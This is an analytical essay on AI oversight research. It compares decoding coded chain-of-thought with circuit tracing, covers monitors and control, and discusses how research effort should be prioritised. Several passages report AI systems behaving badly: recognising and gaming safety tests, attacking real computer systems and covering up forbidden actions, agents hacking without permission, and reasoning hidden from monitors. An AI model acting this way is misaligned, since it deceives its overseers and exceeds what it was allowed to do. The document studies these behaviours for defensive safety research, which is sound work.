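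For the best model, a Coconut version of GPT-2 small, this produced a verified solution for 93% of correct answers when one of three changes had to work, 84% when two did, and 67% when all three did. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers. Moving Coconut from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.2 1B, a model about ten times the size, cut the rate by as much as 49 points, although CODI's rate hardly changed. The test also used only problems whose numbers were all different and each fitted in one token. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) extends this kind of work to models of up to 8 billion parameters and finds that their latent vectors are meaningful and steerable. The evidence therefore no longer comes only from tiny models, though it still comes from designs in the same family as Coconut.

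### A matched example: state capitals

Researchers have used two-step questions about state capitals in work on both tasks, so the two can be compared directly. In their decoding work, Fang and Marks asked their ROT13 model for the capital of the state where the US Secretary of State in 2009 was born. Circuit researchers usually use the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is".

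The computing for a logit-lens readout is easy to calculate. The residual vector in the 70-billion-parameter Llama has 8,192 numbers and the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so scoring every token takes

8,192 × 128,256 ≈ 1.05 billion multiplications.

A forward pass uses each of the roughly 70 billion weights about once per token, so one readout adds 1.5% to the computation. Reading all 80 layers would more than double the computation, but Fang and Marks needed only one well-chosen layer. The J++ lens that Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe multiplies the vector by one more matrix, 8,192 by 8,192, which adds 67 million multiplications and brings the total to 1.6%.

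For coded reasoning 1,000 tokens long, the readouts take about 1 trillion multiplications. Running the model again to recover the activations takes 70 trillion, but this step isn't needed if someone saved them the first time. An 8-billion-parameter model that reads the word list and writes a clean paragraph, about 1,000 tokens in all, takes another 8 trillion. The total, including the rerun, is 79 trillion.

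For an attribution graph, the main cost is the backward passes. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, the paper on the open-source software that most outside researchers use, explain that each feature in the graph needs one backward pass to find what influenced it. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses this software to judge whether generated code is correct, keeps up to 8,192 features per graph and processes them 64 at a time on a single chip. The Dallas prompt is 11 tokens long. If a backward pass takes as many multiplications as a forward pass, the graph for a 2-billion-parameter model takes at most

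8,192 × 11 × 2 billion ≈ 180 trillion multiplications.

The true figure is lower because the method stops gradients from passing through the MLPs. The same graph in a 70-billion-parameter model would take up to 6,300 trillion, or up to 80 times as much as decoding the transcript.

Both tasks take little compute, although the graph takes eighty times as much as the decoding. At the chip speed Ameisen and colleagues assume in their estimates, one H100 would do the decoding in a third of a second and generate the graph for the 70-billion-parameter model in 25 seconds. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, generates graphs for small models in a few seconds, and its users had made almost 5,000 of them by the time it announced the tool.

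The real differences are in set-up and human time:

| | Decoding one ROT13 transcript | One attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | None for the lens | 210 H100-hours for 2 billion parameters; perhaps 230,000 for 70 billion |
| Computing | 79 trillion multiplications | Up to 180 trillion for 2 billion parameters; up to 6,300 trillion for 70 billion |
| Human time | A minute or two to read a paragraph | One to two hours, or about $0.05 for automatic labels and an unknown time to review them |
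| Output explained | The whole transcript | One token |

The figure of 230,000 hours assumes that the chip time needed for training keeps rising with the square of model size, an assumption based on only two estimates. Spread over 5,000 graphs, training would take two and a half minutes of chip time per graph for the small model and 46 hours for the large one. Fine-tuning the ROT13 model to produce encoded reasoning also took about 125 chip-hours, but an overseer who came across such a model wouldn't have to do that step.

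### What the hours buy

In the decoded transcript, the model goes from Hillary Clinton to Illinois to Springfield and double-checks that Chicago isn't the capital. The transcript doesn't show how the network gets from "Illinois" to "Springfield". The graph explains that kind of step, from Texas to Austin, but only for one token on one prompt.

The circuit evidence is stronger on the narrower question of which state the model used. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 two-step questions, half about US states and half about countries, and their method found a group of features for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. People who looked at the other three graphs found the features in two but not in the third. Suppressing the group made the correct answer less likely, and doubling its activity made that answer more likely. Fang and Marks published similarity scores for whole transcripts,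 which don't show how often the translation named the right state, and they didn't edit the coded text to see whether the answer changed.

Hanna and colleagues repeated the Texas-to-California swap in Gemma 2 2B. They multiplied the activity of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their normal strength. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" rose to 30% and became the top answer. The size of the changes needed suggests that the labelled features carry only part of the signal.

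Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, compared human and automatic grouping. Of the 1,182 features in their Dallas graph, a person had grouped 21, which accounted for 30% of the influence running from the prompt to the answer. Their program runs each feature on a few related prompts and groups the features by where they become active. It grouped 458, which accounted for 53%. When the researchers used the groups to redirect the model from each of the other 49 states' capitals to Austin, the automatic groups worked for 40 states, the human ones for 38, and random features for none. In this case the program did about as well as the person, and neither explained much more than half of the computation.

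### Why the comparison favours the cipher

A shift cipher is about the easiest kind of code to break, and the reasoning in this test consists mostly of common names and stock phrases. The experiment would be a fairer comparison with circuit tracing if the model had developed its own code and nobody had a key to check the translation against.

The example is also an easy one for finding circuits. Questions about capitals are among the most studied in the field, and they have one intermediate step with a familiar name. When Birardi and Paulo tried the same kind of swap on other subjects, allowing the best of several settings for each pair, it worked for 73% of pairs of states and 78% of pairs of fictional characters and their authors. The rate was 42% for companies and their founders, and 19% for paintings and the first names of their painters. The example therefore compares an easy code with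 an easy circuit, so it can't establish a general ratio of difficulty between the two tasks.

### The case that decoding is easier

When a model writes an encoded chain of thought, each token is fed back into the model as input. If the model's reasoning depends on this text, later forward passes have to extract its meaning, so the weights must contain a working decoder. Researchers can look for the decoder by examining what the model represents as it processes the text, or they can simply ask the model to translate.

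This is a good argument, but it proves less than it seems to. The model may be able to use a code it can't explain, just as people follow grammar rules they can't state, and it may give a false translation. Features inside a circuit also have "readers", since every layer of a network has to use what earlier layers computed, and that hasn't made circuits easy to understand. Text is different because its reader is the whole model, which first learned to process human language. If later training leaves that ability in place, the meaning of a coded word probably ends up near the meaning of some English word, as Fang and Marks found for ROT13. A model that has moved away from English during training would be less help in decoding.

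The limited amount of information that text can carry is another reason for optimism. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 128,256 can carry at most log₂ 128,256 ≈ 17 bits. The residual vector that produced it has 8,192 numbers, which take up 131,072 bits of storage at 16 bits each, about 7,700 times as much. A 1,000-token transcript can therefore carry at most 17,000 bits from one step to the next, while a reader of latent vectors seems to face thousands of times more.

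But the memory a vector takes up is a poor measure of how much there is to read in it. The weights and the tokens so far determine the vector, so after a 20-token prompt it can't take more different values than there are 20-token prompts. At 17 bits per token, that limits it to 20 × 17 = 340 bits of information. The same limit holds along a latent chain if the model makes no random choices, because the question then determines every vector in the chain. The vectors add no information to the question, but they hold results the model has computed from it, and an overseer wants to read those results.

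The model also uses only some of what a vector holds. An intermediate result below 100, for example, takes less than 7 bits when a CODI vector carries it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that for three of their four latent models on arithmetic, the ten highest-scoring tokens held at least 90% of the probability in a typical case. For the fourth, reaching that share took about 5,000 tokens. These token counts reflect only what the vocabulary can express, but they suggest that reading a vector isn't 7,700 times as hard as reading a token, and that the difficulty varies widely between models.

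A narrow channel can still be illegible, since a random-looking string of 17,000 bits could be impossible to decipher. The bandwidth argument puts an upper bound on how much a model can pass along in text. That bound helps in judging what a translation might be missing, but it is little help in estimating how much work the translation takes.

### The case that it is not

If the shorthand changes with the next model or checkpoint, someone has to decode it again. Circuit tracing has a similar problem because a new model needs new transcoders, but producing those mostly takes computing power. Decoding a private vocabulary may take skilled people, and nobody has measured how long they would need.

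Translations are also harder to check, at least when no original exists. With a circuit, a researcher can suppress a group of features and see whether the answer changes. This advantage comes more from common practice than from the nature of the tasks, since researchers can also transplant coded passages between transcripts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also used altered prompts to show that predictions based on a reading of latent vectors can turn out wrong. They add that even a verified solution may not be the one the model used.

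Interventions aren't a perfect check on circuits either. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graphs. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs predicted fairly well which effects would be large, but an individual link could easily be misleading.

Long latent chains are where I would least trust an extrapolation from small experiments.

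If errors were independent, a reader who gets each step right 95% of the time would get all of a six-step chain right 74% of the time (0.95⁶), but all of a 100-step chain only 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰). Real errors wouldn't be independent, and a chain that repeats itself gives the reader more than one chance. Longer chains also have many more possible connections. Six vectors have 15 pairs in which one might depend on the other, while 1,000 vectors have 499,500. Ordinary text has just as many pairs, but written reasoning usually contains phrases like "since she was born in Illinois" that show which steps depend on which, and a latent chain doesn't.

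What Schulz calls alien reasoning is hard to study with either method, because a researcher trying to label a feature in a circuit also lacks a word for the concept. Circuit researchers have one small advantage, since they can study a feature without naming it. They can record what activates it and what it affects, suppress it, and predict the result. That would be enough to show that the feature causes a harmful action, but not to explain to anyone else what the model was thinking.

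### Whether interpretability could match a readable chain of thought

In a short forum post, *Could mech interp ever be as good as chain of thought?*, MacDermott imagines that ten years of "monumental progress" allow researchers to explain any output of a network roughly and make very good guesses at a model's hidden reasons. MacDermott suggests that this would be much like what we already have with models that write out their reasoning. Anyone who thinks a readable but possibly unfaithful chain of thought is too weak a basis for trusting a very capable AI should therefore say how good interpretability would have to be to do better.

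One commenter puts the figure at "99+" percent without deriving it, and it isn't obvious what the percentage would measure. Current methods give satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, so explaining 99% of a model's outputs would be far beyond them. Even that would be little comfort if the model could arrange for its worst behaviour to fall in the remaining 1%. Another commenter raises this worry explicitly, and doubts that people could track every thought of a human-level AI, let alone a superintelligence, in a way it couldn't dodge. The same commenter strongly supports using interpretability as a lie detector, which is a much easier goal because it requires finding one signal rather than explaining everything.

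In a third reply, a commenter mostly agrees with MacDermott but expects reinforcement learning to make the chain of thought less faithful, and thinks it probably won't weaken interpretability in the same way. The prediction about the chain of thought has held up fairly well. GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It isn't clear how much of either change came from reinforcement learning. The prediction about interpretability is untested, and training that garbles the chain of thought could also change the representations that interpretability tools read.

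MacDermott's comparison is most persuasive while the chain of thought is readable, because the alternative to interpretability is then evidence that takes almost no effort to read. Once the text needs decoding, the alternative is a translation of uncertain accuracy, so interpretability has a lower standard to meet.

### When the ranking reverses

The five measures can be combined into a rough formula for the human effort behind each usable result:

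E = (S/N + h + v) / q

S is the set-up time in hours, and N is the number of cases that share it. h is the time spent on each case, v is the time spent checking it, and q is the share of cases that produce something usable. For graphs read by hand, q is about a quarter and E is the four to eight hours calculated earlier, not counting checking.

Suppose a team needs 200 hours to work out a model's private shorthand and then six minutes to read and check each transcript. The 200 hours are invented, since no real figure exists. If the code lasts for 10,000 transcripts, each takes about seven minutes, including its share of the 200 hours. If the code changes after 50, each takes just over four hours, about the same as a graph. If AI labeling reduced the human work on a graph to 15 minutes, E for the graph would fall to one hour, and the code would have to last for more than 220 transcripts for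 decoding to take less effort per transcript than a graph. These break-even points favour circuits when the overseer wants to know what the model was thinking throughout a task, because a transcript covers far more of the model's behaviour than a graph does.

Several developments are reducing the effort needed to find circuits. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from Goodfire, finds that ordinary neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. If this holds for the largest models, researchers could skip transcoders, which take hundreds of thousands of chip-hours. *ADAG* (2026) already automates the description of graphs, and Patel and colleagues used it to run their own method on raw neurons. They also labelled graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia, had a language model choose the ten most promising, and found two of those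 interesting. At about 5 cents a graph, the labels for the whole search would have cost around $50. Two finds in 1,000 is a low yield, but the same search by hand would have taken 1,000 hours or more, and no one would have done it.

The ranking also reverses whenever the reasoning isn't in the text. Schulz's proposed safety case has two parts: showing that a model lacks dangerous capabilities when it can't write out its reasoning, and that monitoring would catch any dangerous capabilities it has when it can. If the first part fails, an overseer could translate the text perfectly and still miss the danger entirely, so they have to interpret the activations, however much effort that takes.

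With latent reasoning, the two tasks start to merge. Reading a vector is already a white-box method, and explaining how one vector leads to the next means tracing a circuit through a full pass of the network. Decoding still takes less effort as a first step when the logit lens works, as it does for Coconut on arithmetic. Otherwise, researchers may need to find the circuit to learn what the vector means.

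Finally, finding a circuit can be worth the effort even when the text is in plain English, if a developer wants to know what would change the model's behaviour. More transcripts can help by showing more cases, but if the condition that matters is rare or nobody has thought to test it, spending a few hours on a graph may be the easier way to find it.

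## Deciding where research effort should go

Anyone choosing between projects needs to know how likely the problem is, how much harm a solution would prevent, and how much of the work will happen anyway, as well as how hard the work is. Breaking a simple cipher takes far less work than tracing a circuit, but decoding may not be the better use of a researcher's next year. If existing tools can already read simple codes, more work on reading them won't prevent any further harm. An easy task can also wait until someone needs the result, and by then someone else may have done it.

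### A rule for the next researcher-year

These inputs combine into a simple formula for the value of one more year of a researcher's time:

V = p × H × (r − a)

Here p is the chance that the problem arises in a system that could do serious harm, and H is the harm a full solution would avert, on a scale from 0 to 100. The share of the problem that an extra researcher-year would solve is r, and a is the part of that progress that other people would make in time anyway. The numbers in this table are invented to show how the rule works:

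| Line of research | p | H | r | a | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineering whole models | 50% | 100 | 0.2% | 0.05% | 0.075 |
| Monitoring activations | 50% | 60 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0.18 |
| Decoding coded text | 10% | 60 | 3% | 0.5% | 0.15 |
| Keeping reasoning readable | 50% | 60 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.24 |

Each line of research addresses a different problem, so p means something different in each row. For decoding, p is the chance that dangerous models will reason in a code. For monitoring activations, it is the chance that they will do their dangerous reasoning without writing it down.

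Decoding is the easiest of these lines of research, since a researcher-year solves 3% of the problem, but it ranks third because the problem probably won't arise. If p, the probability that it arises, were 20% instead of 10%, decoding's value would double to 0.30 and it would rank first. At 16%, it would tie with keeping reasoning readable. A sceptic might put p at 2% and a pessimist at 50%, which would make decoding worth anything from 0.03 to 0.75. A better forecast of p would improve the decision about decoding more than a better estimate of the hours each transcript takes.

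Different inputs matter more for the other lines of research. Monitoring activations would come first, at 0.30, if other people were going to make 0.5% of progress instead of 0.9%. Reverse-engineering would also reach 0.30 if AI agents made it four times as productive and *a* grew in proportion. An equal speed-up across all four lines would not change the ranking.

The rule treats the four lines as independent, but they affect one another. If work on readability cut the chance of coded reasoning from 10% to 5%, decoding would be worth half as much. The rule also leaves out timing. A solution that arrives after the first dangerous system is worth much less, so the rule should multiply V by the chance of finishing in time, which is probably lowest for reverse-engineering whole models.

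Estimates of p also depend on how models behave. Mills observes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) that models may be getting safer while getting harder to monitor. If they are safer, every p in the table should fall. But some of the evidence that a model is safe comes from monitoring it, and this evidence becomes weaker as monitoring gets harder.

### Where effort goes now

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers apply fairly simple tools, such as probes and steering, to concrete safety problems. This category excludes attempts to reverse-engineer whole models, so the estimate isn't a count of people who trace circuits. The whole field is larger. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, says mechanistic interpretability has grown from a handful of researchers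 to hundreds in five years.

A comparable figure for decoding is hard to find. The ROT13 experiment, the study of meaningless filler and the study of Coconut and CODI have six authors between them, one of whom worked on two of the three. This count is a very rough guide, because it leaves out unpublished work and doesn't measure how much time each author spent. But if the true number of researchers is in the low tens or below, one more person would make a much bigger difference to decoding than to pragmatic interpretability, where a new researcher adds only 2% to 3% to existing effort.

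Two of the largest interpretability teams have announced a change of direction. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now starts from a safety problem and chooses a "proxy task", an objective test that should measure progress on the problem. It then uses the simplest method that works, whether or not that method counts as mechanistic interpretability.

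Their reasons include the pace of AI progress and disappointment with earlier work. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged their progress by how accurately a short list of features could reconstruct an activation. In hindsight, they could not say how small the error had to be for the features to be useful. They learned far more from trying the features on practical tasks, though the results were often poor. Near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach to them, but they don't rule it out or think everyone should stop pursuing it.

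Their main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but researchers realised that the model was recognising the tests. When they subtracted a direction associated with being tested from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They could do this without knowing the circuit behind the behaviour.

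Anthropic's team announced a similar shift on 3 December 2026. Lindsey explains that the team had aimed to understand a network's mechanisms fully by breaking it into parts, but now prioritises work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It focuses on detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, while still doing some basic science. One reason is that models now do more of their thinking outside the text they write. Another is that Claude and other models have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

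Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult, while translating its activations into text is proving easier. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that do this translation, though its team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

The two announcements are some evidence that full reverse-engineering is progressing too slowly, but they aren't independent. The researchers read each other's work, and DeepMind's leading example came from Lindsey's team. The teams also choose projects to suit their own circumstances. A laboratory about to release a model urgently needs monitors, whereas a university group may be better placed to work on questions that take ten years.

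Other funding may be moving in the opposite direction. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who argues that whole networks may be much easier to understand than researchers had thought.

### The case for reverse-engineering whole models

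In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that researchers gave up too early on studying neurons directly. Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, and researchers usually attributed this to superposition. Cammarata thinks most of these neurons have a single function that has expanded in understandable ways. In one example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would think they were unrelated.

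Part of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change to the model's size or training data, 99–100% of them were. For Qwen3-32B, a language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

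These estimates are preliminary, and Cammarata says they depend on how much weak activity is counted and what qualifies as one job. Other researchers are doubtful. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model.

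Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be right, because someone could describe 90% of the neurons without knowing how they work together. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) examines one obstacle to learning how they do. Features share the limited space of the residual stream, so a network can have strong connections between features that are never active together. These "interference weights" look like part of a mechanism but do nothing useful, and may harm the model's performance. The problem would remain even if researchers had a perfect list of features. Turner and colleagues studied it in a one-layer model, which suggests that much of this work remains to be done.

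One argument for ambitious research doesn't depend on current results. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their discoveries would be useful, let alone restricted themselves to plans that would work within ten years. Choosing projects for their expected impact could steer people away from the most important breakthroughs. Another commenter replies that nearly all progress comes from small improvements, and that these can greatly reduce the risk without solving the whole problem.

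The first commenter is right that my earlier rule works badly for such research, since nobody can estimate r for a discovery without knowing what it will be. That is a reason for some people to work without a fixed target, but it doesn't determine how many. The historical examples also leave out the many scientists who followed their curiosity without discovering much, and Newton, unlike people working to a deadline, had no time limit.

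*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that pragmatic research judges work on a model's internals by the same tests as other methods, even though studying internals takes extra resources. The work that survives is then whatever scores well, even if nobody understands the model any better. Amer (2026), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, supports DeepMind's new approach but asks how researchers would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking the real goal. For example, a test built around unspoken awareness of being tested may become useless once models represent that awareness differently. DeepMind's team recommends that researchers look for faults in their own proxies, and Amer asks who should do this, how and when.

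### Whether interpretability can detect deception

Much of the hope for interpretability rests on the idea that an AI could tell its overseers whatever they wanted to hear, but faking its thoughts would be much harder. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for the field in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. In a 2025 reply, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda writes that he used to believe interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but now thinks people were holding other methods to a stricter standard than interpretability.

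Superposition and the errors in current tools make it hard to be confident about what a model represents, even if the model isn't hiding anything. Failing to find deception is only weak evidence that there is none. Nanda suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and doubts that either interpretability or tests of a model's behaviour can be that reliable against a superintelligence. He is less sure what would happen if large numbers of AI researchers worked on the problem.

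Nanda still wants interpretability to be one of several safeguards, because it may catch things the others miss. Suppose a monitor that reads text misses 20% of harmful acts and a monitor that reads activations misses 50%. If their errors are independent, together they miss 10%. If the second catches only acts that the first already catches, they still miss 20%. An unreliable monitor can therefore be worth building if it makes different mistakes. This is a much easier target than 99.9%, so white-box monitoring appeals even to people who have given up on explaining whole models.

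One of the post's critics proposes that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only the part they understood and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another commenter replies that explanations so far cover at most about 20–50% of even the small parts of a model they try to explain. Nanda adds that an explanation made of countless rules of thumb could still behave unexpectedly when all the rules act together, though he might accept the proposal under a stricter definition of understanding. The proposal describes success well but gives no reason to think it is close.

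A stronger objection is that one alternative, asking a model about its goals, may work much better in small experiments than in commercial products, because companies train those models heavily to sound friendly. A model's internals could then be more reliable evidence of its goals than its answers are. Nanda agrees in principle but thinks some behavioural tests could work despite this training.

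Another critic, who works on AI control (methods for using an AI safely even if it is working against its overseers), thinks Nanda relies too much on the chain of thought. The AIs that most need controlling may reason in ways we can't read, so the critic's research mostly assumes that chain-of-thought monitoring won't be available. Nanda had called such monitoring "lower hanging fruit" than interpretability. That was reasonable advice in 2025, but the critic's assumption looks more realistic now that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor.

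### What 25 experts expect

Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit organisations and universities about how overseeing AI might become harder. They used the interviews, a literature review and their own analysis to identify more than twenty ways current oversight could weaken. They rated each by how likely it was to occur before AI fully automates AI research and how much damage it would do. "Likely" in these ratings means a 55–75% chance.

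Each of these changes is uncertain, but Taylor and colleagues conclude that oversight as a whole will probably weaken unless people intervene. They consider the chain of thought the most informative signal available today. Watching only a model's actions provides a minimum level of oversight, which is enough when an action is recognizably harmful on its own, but not in general. White-box methods are a promising backup but aren't ready to replace reading the chain of thought. Developers have started deploying simple probes in products, while more advanced methods remain experimental.

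Many of the experts also saw promise in training models to be more forthcoming, for example by confessing to misbehaviour. They thought that, with enough work, this could become a central part of oversight as models rely less on written reasoning. They disagreed about whether such training would still work in real use, since a model might learn to be honest only when it expects to be checked.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers track and report changes that affect oversight, design systems so that people can still oversee them, and invest in new methods as fallbacks. These recommendations support spreading research effort rather than choosing one approach. They reflect the judgement of a fairly small group, many of whom work on these problems and may be inclined to think them important. But events since the study came out in May 2026, before Astra, have mostly fitted its prediction.

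### Whether latent reasoning will replace text

The experts also disagreed about whether latent reasoning architectures will become dominant. This matters for decoding because a decoder for written text is no use on a model that doesn't write its reasoning down.

Competition is the main reason to expect a transition away from models that put every reasoning step into words. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, note that removing this requirement could make models considerably more efficient and capable. If one company gained a large advantage this way, its rivals would find it hard not to do the same.

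OpenAI's Astra model may be a step in this direction. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reports that a new technique improved the model's performance but made it reveal less of its thinking. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, identifies the technique as "recurrent depth", in which a model runs the same layers repeatedly before writing the next token. OpenAI hasn't clearly confirmed this. The reported design would keep the chain of thought but let the model do more reasoning without it. Davies and Bearman write that no leading model has been confirmed to use a latent reasoning architecture.

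There are also good reasons to doubt that text will disappear. In the small experiment described earlier, which gave all three answering modes the same training, latent reasoning was about as accurate as written reasoning, so its advantage was mostly speed. Latent reasoning can also be slower to train. Chips can process every token of a written solution at once because the whole text is already there, but in a latent chain each vector has to be computed before the next step can start.

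Text is also useful to developers, who can read it to find out why a model failed. Models can use it to exchange information with tools, people and one another. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has said the company is committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable. But OpenAI released Astra despite the decline in monitorability, so this commitment is weak evidence of what the company would do if giving up readable reasoning offered a large advantage.

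I think a partial transition is more likely than a complete one in the next few years. Models would still write, but they would need to write less for a problem of the same difficulty. That would make monitoring activations more valuable, but it would raise the value of decoding much less.

### Keeping reasoning readable

Developers can reduce the need for decoding by keeping models' reasoning readable. Korbak and colleagues called this readability a "fragile opportunity" in the title of their 2025 paper. Training can damage it. A model penalised for writing about bad intentions may stop writing about them but still act on them, which leaves overseers worse off than before.

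A recent incident suggests that readable reasoning is valuable, and that sometimes the most valuable extra work is to turn on a monitor that already exists. OpenAI's agents took part in a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Davies and Bearman call it arguably the most significant publicly acknowledged case of AI agents acting without permission. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. A better decoder would have made no difference, because the monitor was off.

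Companies may hesitate to keep their models' reasoning readable unless their competitors do too. If unreadable reasoning makes models cheaper or more capable, a company that avoids it gives up that advantage, while everyone shares the benefit of readability. Davies and Bearman find that most leading developers appear to consider monitorability important, citing Korbak and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They argue that regular disclosure by all leading developers would assure each company that its competitors were doing their part and make it embarrassing to let monitorability decline.

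Astra is a partial test of this argument. OpenAI reported the model's reduced monitorability and faced considerable criticism, including questions from a US senator, but released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman accept that damage to a company's reputation may not be enough. Stronger measures, such as an agreement between developers or a condition for release, would require more than research, so the r for this line depends partly on politics.

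Preserving readability will also stop helping if more capable models no longer need to write out much of their reasoning. It could still be worth doing for the years it helps, especially if researchers use that time to make white-box monitors reliable.

### Decoding before it is needed

The best argument for working on decoding now is that good tests are easier to build before real codes appear. Researchers can train a model to use a known code and then check a translation against the original text, which may not exist for a real code. Starting only when a dangerous model begins to reason in code could also mean finishing too late. If a reliable decoder takes two years to build and unreadable reasoning becomes common within one, nobody will be able to read that reasoning for a year.

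However, early work could easily prepare for the wrong code, since a code that emerged from reinforcement learning might be nothing like ROT13. A working decoder could also weaken the case for keeping reasoning readable, since a developer might accept garbled text because it can be translated.

A small pilot would avoid most of these problems. Researchers could train a model by reinforcement learning until its reasoning became hard to read, then test whether a logit lens or a natural language autoencoder could recover the steps its answers depend on. Training the ROT13 model took little compute, but getting an unreadable code to emerge by itself might take much more.

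In the invented table, decoding has a value of 0.15, assuming a researcher-year solves 3% of the problem. An estimate of 6% from the pilot would raise that value to 0.33 and move decoding from third place to first, while an estimate of 1% would lower it to 0.03 and move decoding to last. The pilot is therefore worth running before anyone hires a large team.

### Signs that should move effort

Davies and Bearman describe chain-of-thought monitoring as depending on five conditions, in order. The chain of thought has to exist and be necessary for hard problems, be readable, reflect the model's actual reasoning, allow a monitor to catch harmful behaviour, and reveal more than the model's actions do. For each condition, they searched 21 candidate indicators for one that would be both informative and practical to publish. When several indicators get worse at once, the first condition in the order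 that no longer holds shows where monitoring first failed, and the research needed depends on which condition that is.

| Observable sign | Where effort should move |
|---|---|
| A developer confirms that a model passes vectors from step to step instead of text | From decoding text to reading latent vectors |
| Legibility scores fall, but changing the text still changes the answer | To decoding |
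| The text stays legible but no longer reflects how the model reaches its answers | To monitoring activations, and to circuits where the cause matters |
| The text reveals the harmful plan, but the monitor misses it | To better monitors |
| White-box monitors catch real incidents that text monitors missed, with few false alarms | To deploying those monitors, and testing whether training weakens them |
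| Circuit explanations predict failures in large models that nobody had noticed | To reverse-engineering whole models |

The fifth indicator, which Davies and Bearman call uplift, can put an upper limit on how much decoding would help. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful acts when it can read the reasoning and 60% when it sees only the actions, so the reasoning adds 30 percentage points. If a later model's text becomes garbled and the monitor catches only 65%, a perfect decoder could recover about 25 points, as long as the garbled text still contains the same information. If the rate falls to 65% while the text stays clear, a decoder can't recover any of the loss.

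Outsiders can't yet follow these signs closely. Davies and Bearman found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published results for some of the five indicators, and that every indicator has been reported by at least one company, but none reports all five. Most results come from the companies' own private tests, which other people can't repeat or compare across models. A missing chain of thought is also ambiguous, because a company may hide it to stop competitors from training on it. Outside testers would therefore need access to the raw text and architectural details. Davies and Bearman suggest placing independent evaluators inside the companies or having an independent organisation verify their reports.

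The reports available so far give more reason to work on monitoring activations than on decoding. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models, but that its reasoning remains legible and shows no spontaneous obfuscation. Astra's reasoning is also mostly readable, but the model can do much more without writing it out. The main reason to favor decoding is AISI's preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning becomes less legible over a long task. If further tests confirm this, and editing the unclear passages changes what the model does, decoding should get more of the next year's effort.
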